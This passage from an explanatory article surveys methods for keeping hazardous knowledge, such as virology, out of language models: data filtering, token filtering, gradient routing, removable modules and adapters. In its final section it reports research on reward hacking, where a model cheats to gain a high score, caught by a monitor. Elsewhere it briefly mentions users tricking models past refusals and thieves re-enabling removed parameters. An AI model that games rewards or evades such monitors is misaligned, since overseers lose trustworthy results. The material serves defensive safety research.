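3. Pass the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the forget domain. Delete those that score above a chosen threshold.

A keyword search takes almost no compute, and it cleared about 92% of the 410 million documents in the main training set without further checks. The blocklist is deliberately broad and includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In one test it caught 98% of forget-domain documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged belonged to other subjects. The classifier recovers some of these. Its labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite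 many of the examples as lectures, exams and articles.

They set the threshold at a score of about 1% because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. With a threshold of 50%, the pipeline deleted just 0.94% of the main training documents.

Training had a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96% of documents. The researchers filled the gap with documents that had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science roughly constant.

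Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of them in the main phase. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to match the unfiltered baseline's token count. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end chips.

Filtering added 0.83% to the training computation when the classifier ran in both phases, and 0.61% with the weak filter. Generating examples to train the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%. The percentage should fall for bigger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also grows with the number of parameters.

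### Scores before any attack

The WMDP biology questions were a poor measure of the filtered models' biology knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models only the four answer options, without the question, and the models still picked the right one 50–55% of the time. A model could therefore score well above chance without being trained on any text about the forget domain.

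The researchers made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, the model gets only the question, without the options, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This format doesn't suit questions with options such as "all of the above", so they removed 197 such questions and kept 1,076.

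| Test | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Stricter multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

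On the original questions, the model trained with the strong filter seems to keep more than half of the baseline's lead over guessing. When it cannot compare the answer options, it does no better than guessing. Much of its apparent knowledge was probably skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

On the stricter multiple-choice test, the score is still about ten points above chance. This may be because harmless biology helps a model rule out implausible answers or because some forget-domain text passed the filter, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reaching chance from 36% is also easier than reaching it from a stronger model's score. The researchers trained their models only until the baseline passed 50% on the original questions, and similar open models perform better.

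They ruled out one possible explanation, that filtering had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were unfamiliar with the format. They gave the baseline and the weakly filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the stricter questions, so the gap stayed at about ten points.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mostly from a reading test on which it scored 54%, against 47% for the baseline. In a separate evaluation the same baseline scored 52%, so the gain is probably noise. EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* project, wrote in a blog post that it was surprised that deleting almost a tenth of the data did so little damage. The result persuaded the group that filtering too little is a more common problem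 than filtering too much.

Before any attack, document filtering was only about as good as the best post-hoc methods. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for forget-domain text away from their original direction. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so when the model could not see the options. But a filtered model's failures are better evidence of missing knowledge, because nobody trained it to withhold anything. Fine-tuning later confirmed that the methods differ greatly.

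### Filtering at AI companies

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered documents from a larger pool so both models in a pair received the same number of training examples.

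Their filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which they calculate from the part of the score above guessing:

> (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gave a 46% reduction on the original WMDP biology questions, although the models and mix of questions differ.

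The drop was modest partly because Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which left little measurable knowledge to remove. The result shows that the filter affected the intended subject without obvious side effects, but it is weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a model that knew the subject well. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

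The researchers had no labelled documents for choosing a filter, so they tested six kinds of classifier on texts written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model given written instructions about what to flag, was the most accurate. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a classifier catches every harmful document and raises no false alarms. The researchers instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, because running Claude over all the training data would have cost too much.

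The researchers also tried a two-step filter that used the large model as well as the small one. Models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic texts they used to test the classifiers. A classifier's high test score is therefore weak evidence that the filter will work, and the only direct check is to train a model on the filtered data.

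Companies publish little about the filtering they do on models they release. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety but that none explained the method, said how much data they removed or measured the effect on the model's capabilities. Documents for models released in 2026 are still brief:

- In a public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety".
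- In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including the removal of duplicates and the use of classifiers.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. The developers of the Beam model removed duplicates, sexual content and some personal data, and they plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future.

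None of these statements describes a filter for weapons knowledge. If Anthropic used one on its 2026 models, it did not keep that knowledge out of them, because the company assumes that Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic relies on classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, access controls, and protection against theft of the parameters. Only a company that keeps its parameters private can rely on these safeguards.

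A filter of this kind may also be impractical for some subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also raises the question of how to extend filtering to more languages and to data other than text. The web text in *Deep Ignorance* was in English, so its list of technical terms would need an equivalent for every other language in a model's training data.

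### Filtering single words

Many documents mix forget-domain and retain-domain text. Rathi and Radford measured how common this is in a large collection of educational web pages. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than one-tenth medical. A document filter removed 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. At least another 19% of the documents were more than one-tenth medical and stayed in.

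They filtered individual tokens instead. Loss masking ignores the loss on a medical token but leaves the token in the text. Token removal also replaces it with a blank symbol, so that the model never reads it. The difference is easiest to see in a sentence such as "He caught malaria in the swamp and took quinine, which tasted bitter." Suppose that each word is one token and that the classifier labels only "malaria" and "quinine" as medical:

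| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering, if it flags the document | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "malaria" and "quinine" |
| Token removal | He caught [blank] in the swamp and took [blank], which tasted bitter. | Every word except "malaria" and "quinine" |

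Both forms of token filtering set w to 0 for a medical token in the update rule. Token removal also changes the context for later words, which loss masking leaves unchanged.

Loss masking deletes data in the sense that a weight of zero removes "quinine" from the tokens the model learns to predict. It also suppresses gradients, since the developer keeps the sentence and cancels only part of its gradient. The rest of the gradient still passes through the medical words. The model uses its internal representation of "quinine" to predict "bitter", so the optimizer step adjusts the parameters that produce this representation. After many such sentences, the model may associate quinine with bitterness and malaria with swamps, even though it was never trained to predict "quinine" or "malaria".

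Loss masking could thus leave some knowledge latent. The model would predict medical text badly because it rarely produces medical words, but it would still have useful representations of the words it reads. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, and their loss-masked models were easier to retrain than their token-removal models. Removing the tokens prevents the model from learning from them as context, but makes the remaining text less coherent. In the example, the model has to learn that something unspecified tasted bitter.

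To apply either method, the researchers needed labels for individual tokens, which are much harder to obtain than labels for documents. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the researchers selected about 600 whose descriptions were medical. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that they would catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

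This procedure was too expensive to run on the full training data, so they used its labels to train a smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus. Its best version had 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.89. Errors at this level matter, especially when they leave medical tokens in the data.

### Token filtering against document filtering

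Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering, using models with 521 million parameters. They adjusted the classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a model on each version of the data, and measured its loss on medical and biological research papers. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

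Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the methods scale. They measured the slowdown, which is the inverse of the compute ratio, on medical text. They compared finished baselines of different sizes, whereas Roland and colleagues followed a single baseline through its training.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The token-removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

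The 7,000-fold figure for token removal is less precise than it looks, because the researchers probably had to extend their curve to reach it. A common rule of thumb is that the best model size grows with the square root of the available computation. By that rule, the baseline that matches token removal would have about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest size in the main comparison. The baseline that matches document filtering would have about 330 million, well within the range tested.

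As with the compute ratio, a moderate difference in loss can produce a large slowdown. Suppose the baseline's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to a filtered model whose loss is 19% higher than the fully trained baseline's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one whose loss is 56% higher.

Both methods became more effective as models grew. On medical text, the filtered models improved more slowly with additional computation than the baselines did. If the baseline's loss falls as C^(−a) and the filtered model's as C^(−b), with b smaller than a, the slowdown grows in proportion to

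> C^(1 − b/a)

For example, if b is half of a, using 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown ten times larger. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but only if the trend continues. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn the forget domain from the few examples that the filter misses, or from material in a user's prompt. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text.

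The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how well the model predicts medical text before anyone modifies it. It does not measure how many medical facts the model has learned or how much computation an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge. An attacker would start from a model that already handles language and general biology, and could fine-tune it with a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining.

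Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking has an unfair advantage on this measure because it acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so they also gave their largest models exams and open questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

The methods differed more clearly on the open questions. Token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the baseline, while document filtering reduced accuracy less. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled account of food poisoning. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the token-removal model described a form of cell division. These answers suggest that the models lacked the relevant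 knowledge and not just familiarity with the exam format, although models this small also write poorly about subjects they were trained on.

In a separate test, the researchers delayed loss masking until partway through training. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective by the same measure, so a developer who discovers a problem late cannot get the full benefit by filtering only the remaining data.

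### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A common objection to filtering is that a model needs to understand a subject to recognise dangerous questions about it. On this view, the developer should teach the model the material and then how to respond. Several teams found evidence for this in work on toxic language, where models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well. A filtered model that confidently answered every medical question with nonsense would also be a poor product, even if it could not help anyone do harm.

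Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions while answering general requests normally, then trying new questions of both kinds. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without a notable increase in refusals of general requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

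The result depends partly on how the models refuse. In a second version, the models refused with a single special symbol instead of a sentence. Token removal again gave the best results, but the document-filtered model now made few mistakes on general requests. Reliable refusal may therefore still be possible with document filtering.

The researchers suggest that token removal works because, to refuse medical questions, the model only has to distinguish words it has rarely or never trained on from words it knows. Recognizing toxic language is harder because the same words occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. Consistent with the explanation for medical questions, simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as classifiers trained on the baseline's activations, and the difference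 shrank as the models grew.

The same classifiers were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease when the model had trained on token-filtered data. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about the brain. The experiment also used ordinary health questions, with no disguised requests, so it addresses only the simplest form of the objection.

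O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results conflict because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can only get from a small set of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. When they tested an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a related conclusion, that filtering appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

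Some researchers prefer to keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model learns to answer hazardous questions only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model inserts the marker for approved users, and a user who types it into a request still gets a refusal. One model can therefore serve approved users and everyone else, although it still has the knowledge when it refuses. But anyone who downloads the parameters also controls that software and could insert the marker themselves, so the method offers little protection for an open-weight model.

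## Confining knowledge to parameters that are then removed

Gradient routing also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the trained model, but confines it to parameters that the developer can remove before publishing the model. The developer can keep the complete version for approved users.

### The first version

In the original method, Cloud and colleagues changed backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards through the network, adding up the effect of each intermediate value on the values that depend on it. Gradient routing multiplies each link by a number α, which the developer chooses for each kind of training example:

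> routed gradient at v = sum over later values u of α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a link, the example cannot change any parameter through that link. The α values apply only during the backward pass, so the model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.

An early demonstration by Cloud and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, in this case 32 numbers, and then reconstructs the image from it. They routed the handwritten digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and penalised large values in the code so that the halves would specialise. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Deleting the images of 0–4 would probably have achieved less, since an autoencoder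 trained only on 5–9 could still encode 0–4 well.

For language models, they used a procedure named Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand. Add neurons, the network's processing units, to some of the model's layers, with random starting values.
2. Route. Train the model from scratch on all the text. On selected tokens in forget-domain documents, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it. Train normally on everything else.
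3. Ablate. Remove the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain-domain text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested Expand, Route, Ablate on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the data. With complete labels, the procedure had no advantage over existing methods. RMU raised the forget-domain loss most, and data filtering best resisted relearning when the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget-domain stories. After they adjusted for its general loss of ability, Expand, Route, Ablate resisted relearning about as well as RMU.

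They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on web text, routing just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After ablation, they repaired the model with 32 steps on general text and retrained it for 20 steps on two forget-domain documents:

| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
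| Forget-domain biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The last column shows that the lasting damage fell mainly on biology. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. But they compared the model's loss with its own earlier loss, not with a filtered model's, so the result cannot show that the knowledge was absent. At first, though, ablation hurt performance on general text more than on biology. General text had trained the removable neurons too, and the model had probably come to depend on them.

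### Training the model to work without the removed part

Shilov and colleagues addressed this dependence with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which switches off the removable parameters during part of training. Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately through a large set of neurons. In a 64-million-parameter model, the researchers dedicated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in every block to the forget domain and left all other parameters shared.

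The developer sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Text | What makes the prediction | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget-domain | The whole model | Dedicated parameters only |
| Labelled retain-domain | Shared parameters only, with the dedicated ones set to zero | Shared parameters only |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | All parameters |

Labelled retain-domain text is used to train the shared parameters to work without the dedicated ones. The unlabelled group contains text that the developer's classifier cannot label with confidence. After training, the developer removes the dedicated parameters.

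The original version of routing masks gradients at activations, which lets some forget-domain information into the shared parameters. A small network shows why. An input of 1 passes through a dedicated parameter c = 1 in an early layer. The result then follows two paths, and the network adds their outputs. The shared path multiplies it by a₁ = 2 and then b₁ = 1, and the dedicated path multiplies it by a₂ = 0.5 and then b₂ = 1. Suppose that the loss rises by 1 for every unit of output:

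| Parameter | Ordinary gradient | Gradient blocked at the shared activation | Shared parameters' gradients set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (shared, before the activation) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ (shared, after the activation) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c (dedicated, earlier layer) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Blocking the activation protects a₁ but not b₁, because backpropagation reaches b₁ first. It also cuts the gradient on c to a fifth of its full value, since most of that gradient flows back through the shared path. SGTM avoids both problems because it computes the full gradient before zeroing the shared entries. Cloud and colleagues also masked only some layers, so forget-domain text could update the others freely. When Shilov and colleagues compared the methods on Wikipedia articles, Cloud and colleagues' version finished training with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth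 of the way through its run.

The cleanest test of SGTM used 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Ablation can make a model assign Spanish words far lower probabilities than a complete lack of Spanish knowledge would explain, which makes the loss misleadingly high. The researchers therefore fitted one correction per token to every model, including those trained on filtered data, before measuring the loss.

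With perfect labels, data filtering removed Spanish as well as SGTM did and gave a lower loss on English. SGTM raised English loss the most when the labels were good, probably in part because unlabelled English text, which made up three-quarters of the English data in the main experiment, also trains the dedicated parameters, and ablation discards what they learned. A developer who has perfect labels and wants only one safe model is therefore better off deleting the data. Routing becomes attractive when the developer also wants a model that has the knowledge, or when some forget-domain text is unlabelled, because much of what the model learns from that text still ends up in the dedicated parameters.

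### One module per domain

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed for a developer who wants several such models. It adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP for each forget domain. The original MLP, or core, always runs, and each module's output is added to the core's:

> output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

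Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs. Three settings control how strictly the training separates the domains:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | The share of forget-domain batches that update the core as well as the module | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The share of general batches in which a randomly chosen module also runs and learns | 0.2 |
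| Auxiliary factor | How often forget-domain text appears, compared with its natural frequency | 3, or 4 for code |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general parameters as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the main test the researchers froze them for only about half of those batches. They chose this compromise after experiments on children's stories. When the general parameters never learned from forget-domain text, their compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on forgotten topics. These ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89 when the general parameters learned from all of it. Some shared learning helps the whole model, but it also leaves more forget-domain knowledge after ablation.

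If modules never run on general text during training, switching one on later disturbs the core. In the story experiments, this lowered the core's ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. With moderate core robustness values, the ratio was about 0.93 whether the module was on or off. But if a module always ran during general training, the core came to depend on it, and ablating the module cut the ratio to 0.79.

The main test used an 800-million-parameter model and four forget domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. The general data contained 16 billion tokens, and each domain added about 40 million. The core data included general scientific papers so that a high loss on virology papers would reflect their subject and not just the format of academic writing.

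Roland and colleagues compared five configurations, one with no modules and four with a single module switched on. Data filtering required training five models to match them, while GRAM produced all five configurations in one run, using the same training compute as a single unfiltered baseline. With a module ablated, the model performed about as poorly in that domain as a model never trained on it. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline. In sentences the researchers picked as illustrations, ablation raised the loss mainly on technical words and hardly affected ordinary ones.

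The method also worked with more topics, at least on the stories. As the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed at around 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on kept topics. The ratio on forgotten topics was lower, at 0.65–0.74, but rose slightly with the number of topics. The total amount of text on removable topics was fixed, so each module had less to learn from when there were more topics.

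### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The general data grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the four domains together always added 1%. At each size they measured the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

As the models grew, the compute ratio on forgotten domains fell for both GRAM and data filtering. The researchers suggest that a small baseline mostly learns general features of language, which a filtered model can pick up from other text, while a large baseline also learns more of the subject itself, which the filtered model cannot. This agrees with the trend Rathi and Radford found for filtered medical text.

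In their blog post, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the forgotten domains in absolute terms. The compute ratio falls because the baseline improves faster. For a developer worried about what a model can do for a novice, the absolute level matters more, and the ratio does not measure it.

The largest GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology. In the smaller runs, the training program had mixed some gradients from general text into the modules, which weakened the modules. The researchers had compensated by showing forget-domain text more often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but still showed the extra forget-domain text. When they tested the fix separately at 200 million parameters, it raised the ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on forgotten domains at about 0.7. The virology result therefore probably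 doesn't affect the conclusion about removal, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

### Adding the knowledge to a filtered model afterwards

A developer can get similar results without gradient routing by training a filtered model first and then teaching it each forget domain through a small add-on. The usual form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a large matrix of parameters W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to it:

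> W + B × A

In the 800-million-parameter model, the weight matrix W had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million, while the adapter's matrices A and B together had about 1.0 million. The developer trains one adapter per domain on a mixture of domain text and general text. Removing the adapters leaves the original filtered model, so the developer needs no separate evidence that training kept the knowledge out of the core.

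Roland and colleagues gave LoRA the same total compute as GRAM and found that the two performed about equally well on the four realistic domains. Both stayed close to the results of data filtering at every model size up to 5 billion parameters. In another experiment, they trained LoRA adapters by routing and ordinary modules by later fine-tuning. The results depended mostly on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of add-on.

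The methods differed more on the children's stories, before any attack:

| Method | Compute ratio on general stories | On kept topics | On forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

LoRA had the lowest ratio on forgotten topics, but its model was also worse at general stories. With a fixed compute budget, training the adapters leaves less compute for the core, so at least some of the apparent forgetting is probably a general loss of ability.

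If LoRA does as well on realistic subjects, the case for routing depends mainly on two other results. First, GRAM removes knowledge better when half the training data has no labels. Second, GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same when the researchers also switched on the other three modules, whereas performance fell in every category with all four LoRA adapters active. This matters because four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and a developer might want to give one laboratory both virology and nuclear physics.

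GRAM's advantage is surprising because its training never ran more than one module at a time, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. The advantage's practical value depends on how many combinations a developer needs, since one who needs only two or three could train a separate adapter for each.

LoRA may also work less well with larger amounts of specialised text. The researchers acknowledge that their small domains and single pass through the data favoured LoRA. But a developer can add a LoRA adapter for a new domain at any time, whereas GRAM's domains must be chosen and labelled before pretraining. GRAM would also complicate a large company's training software. For a handful of well-labelled domains, LoRA on a filtered model currently looks like the simpler choice.

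### Separating individual sources

Even 20 modules would be far too few for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright complaint. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method for this purpose, called NULLs. The method divides each MLP into a backbone, which runs on all text, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as an article, gets its own random selection from the pool. A random number generator produces the selection from the source's name, so the developer does not have to store it.

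In their main experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sink neurons. On average, two articles therefore shared only about 1.25% of their sink neurons.

Unlike SGTM, the method does not block any gradients to the backbone. The separation arises during training because an article's sinks are inactive for most other text, which would otherwise overwrite what they learned. If a fact appears in only one article, that article's sinks learn it first. Once they predict it correctly, little error remains to train the backbone. In the backbone, training continues to reinforce facts that appear in many articles. Ghosal and colleagues had found the same effect in 2025 with a method named Memorization Sinks, but its sinks were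 not tied to identifiable sources.

To simulate removing an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. They then asked fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of plausible wrong ones. The model lost most facts specific to the article and kept those that other articles shared. Some article-specific facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict many of these, presumably by inferring them from related text. Two post-hoc methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged shared and specific facts at similar rates.

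A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 clusters of web text. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts when the books' sinks were on and about a city council when they were off. With the sinks off, it had the same loss on the books as a model not trained on them, and when both were fine-tuned on part of the text, they learned the rest at about the same speed. The design did not noticeably reduce general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

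These experiments switched sinks off but did not erase them. This is enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But anyone who downloaded the parameters could use a source's name to work out which sink neurons belong to it, then switch them back on. To prevent that, the developer can set those neurons to zero, but other sources use them too. Each removal would erase about 1.25% of every other source's sinks, and after 55 removals about half of the pool would be gone.

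NULLs also suits copyright better than hazardous knowledge. It is designed to keep facts that several sources share, so a dangerous technique that appears in ten papers could remain after any one of them is removed. To prevent this, the developer would have to define the whole subject as a single source before training, much as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for requests that do not match a predefined source.

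### What the ablated model lacks

Routing can, in principle, meet the strict definition of absence. Suppose an SGTM developer labels every document correctly and leaves none unlabelled. Forget-domain text then never updates the shared parameters, and retain-domain text updates them only while the dedicated parameters are zero. Apart from optimizer details, the ablated model would be the same as a slightly smaller model trained on filtered data. Its parameters would contain no information from the forget domain beyond what the retain domain implies.

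The experiments depart from this ideal. In the test with Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input), which ablation left in place. In the main GRAM test, half the forget-domain batches also updated the core. Some information about the forget domain must therefore remain in both ablated models. The comparison with filtered models suggests that little of it is useful, as do later fine-tuning attacks, in which ablated and filtered models behaved similarly.

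The complete model still has the knowledge and can use it without further training. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's m from 0 to 1, performance on its domain rose smoothly to about the level of the baseline, while performance on general text did not change. With gradient routing, a developer can therefore publish a model from which the knowledge is nearly absent and keep one in which it is fully available.

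### Giving trusted users the complete model

Anthropic proposes using this difference for access control. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology module, and everyone else would get a version without it. A user who tricked the public version into answering a forbidden question would gain little, because that version does not contain the knowledge. Refusal training and classifiers offer no such protection once a user gets past them. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will.

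For this use, the complete model has to be good at the forget domain. Strict SGTM fails this requirement. Shilov and colleagues measured how much compute an unfiltered baseline would need to match each of their models on biology:

| Method | Compute to match the complete model | Compute to match the ablated or filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, strict masking | 15% | 1% |
| SGTM, looser masking | 70% | 12% |
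| Data filtering | No such model | 5% |

In the looser version, biology text could also update the embeddings and part of each MLP, and the dedicated group had four times as many neurons. The complete model became far more useful, but the ablated model kept more biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered data. GRAM's auxiliary spread involves the same trade-off.

A company that keeps the complete model also has to protect it from theft. Someone who stole all the parameters could leave every module switched on and use the capability without any fine-tuning. A company with only a filtered model has no such model to steal. Offering the capability to anyone creates this risk, even if the company does so through a LoRA adapter or a separate unfiltered model.

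Routing makes the sensitive part easy to isolate. The company could store the modules apart from the core, under stricter security, and load them only on the servers that trusted users reach. But each module is small. In the 5-billion-parameter model, a module has about 351 million parameters, or around 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the company had already published the core, a thief would need only that file to complete the model.

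### Training the model to follow instructions

All these experiments used base models. Before release, developers normally fine-tune a base model to follow instructions and then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules, and their blog post lists instruction training as an open problem.

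Instruction training could break down the separation between the core and the modules. If the modules are on during this training, the core may learn to rely on them or absorb forget-domain knowledge from the example answers. If they are off, the core will change without them, and they may no longer work well with it. The developer could alternate between the two, as GRAM does in pretraining, but would then need instruction data with domain labels. For NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that favors preserving the existing separation, but they have not tested this.

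Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They used gradient routing during reinforcement learning to control reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at a task. When an automated monitor detected cheating, they confined the resulting update to an adapter, which they removed after training. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), reports these benefits in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Routing can therefore work during reinforcement learning, at least for a behaviour that first appears there. The experiment did not test whether knowledge separated during pretraining would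 stay separate.

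## What happens when some unwanted data is not labelled

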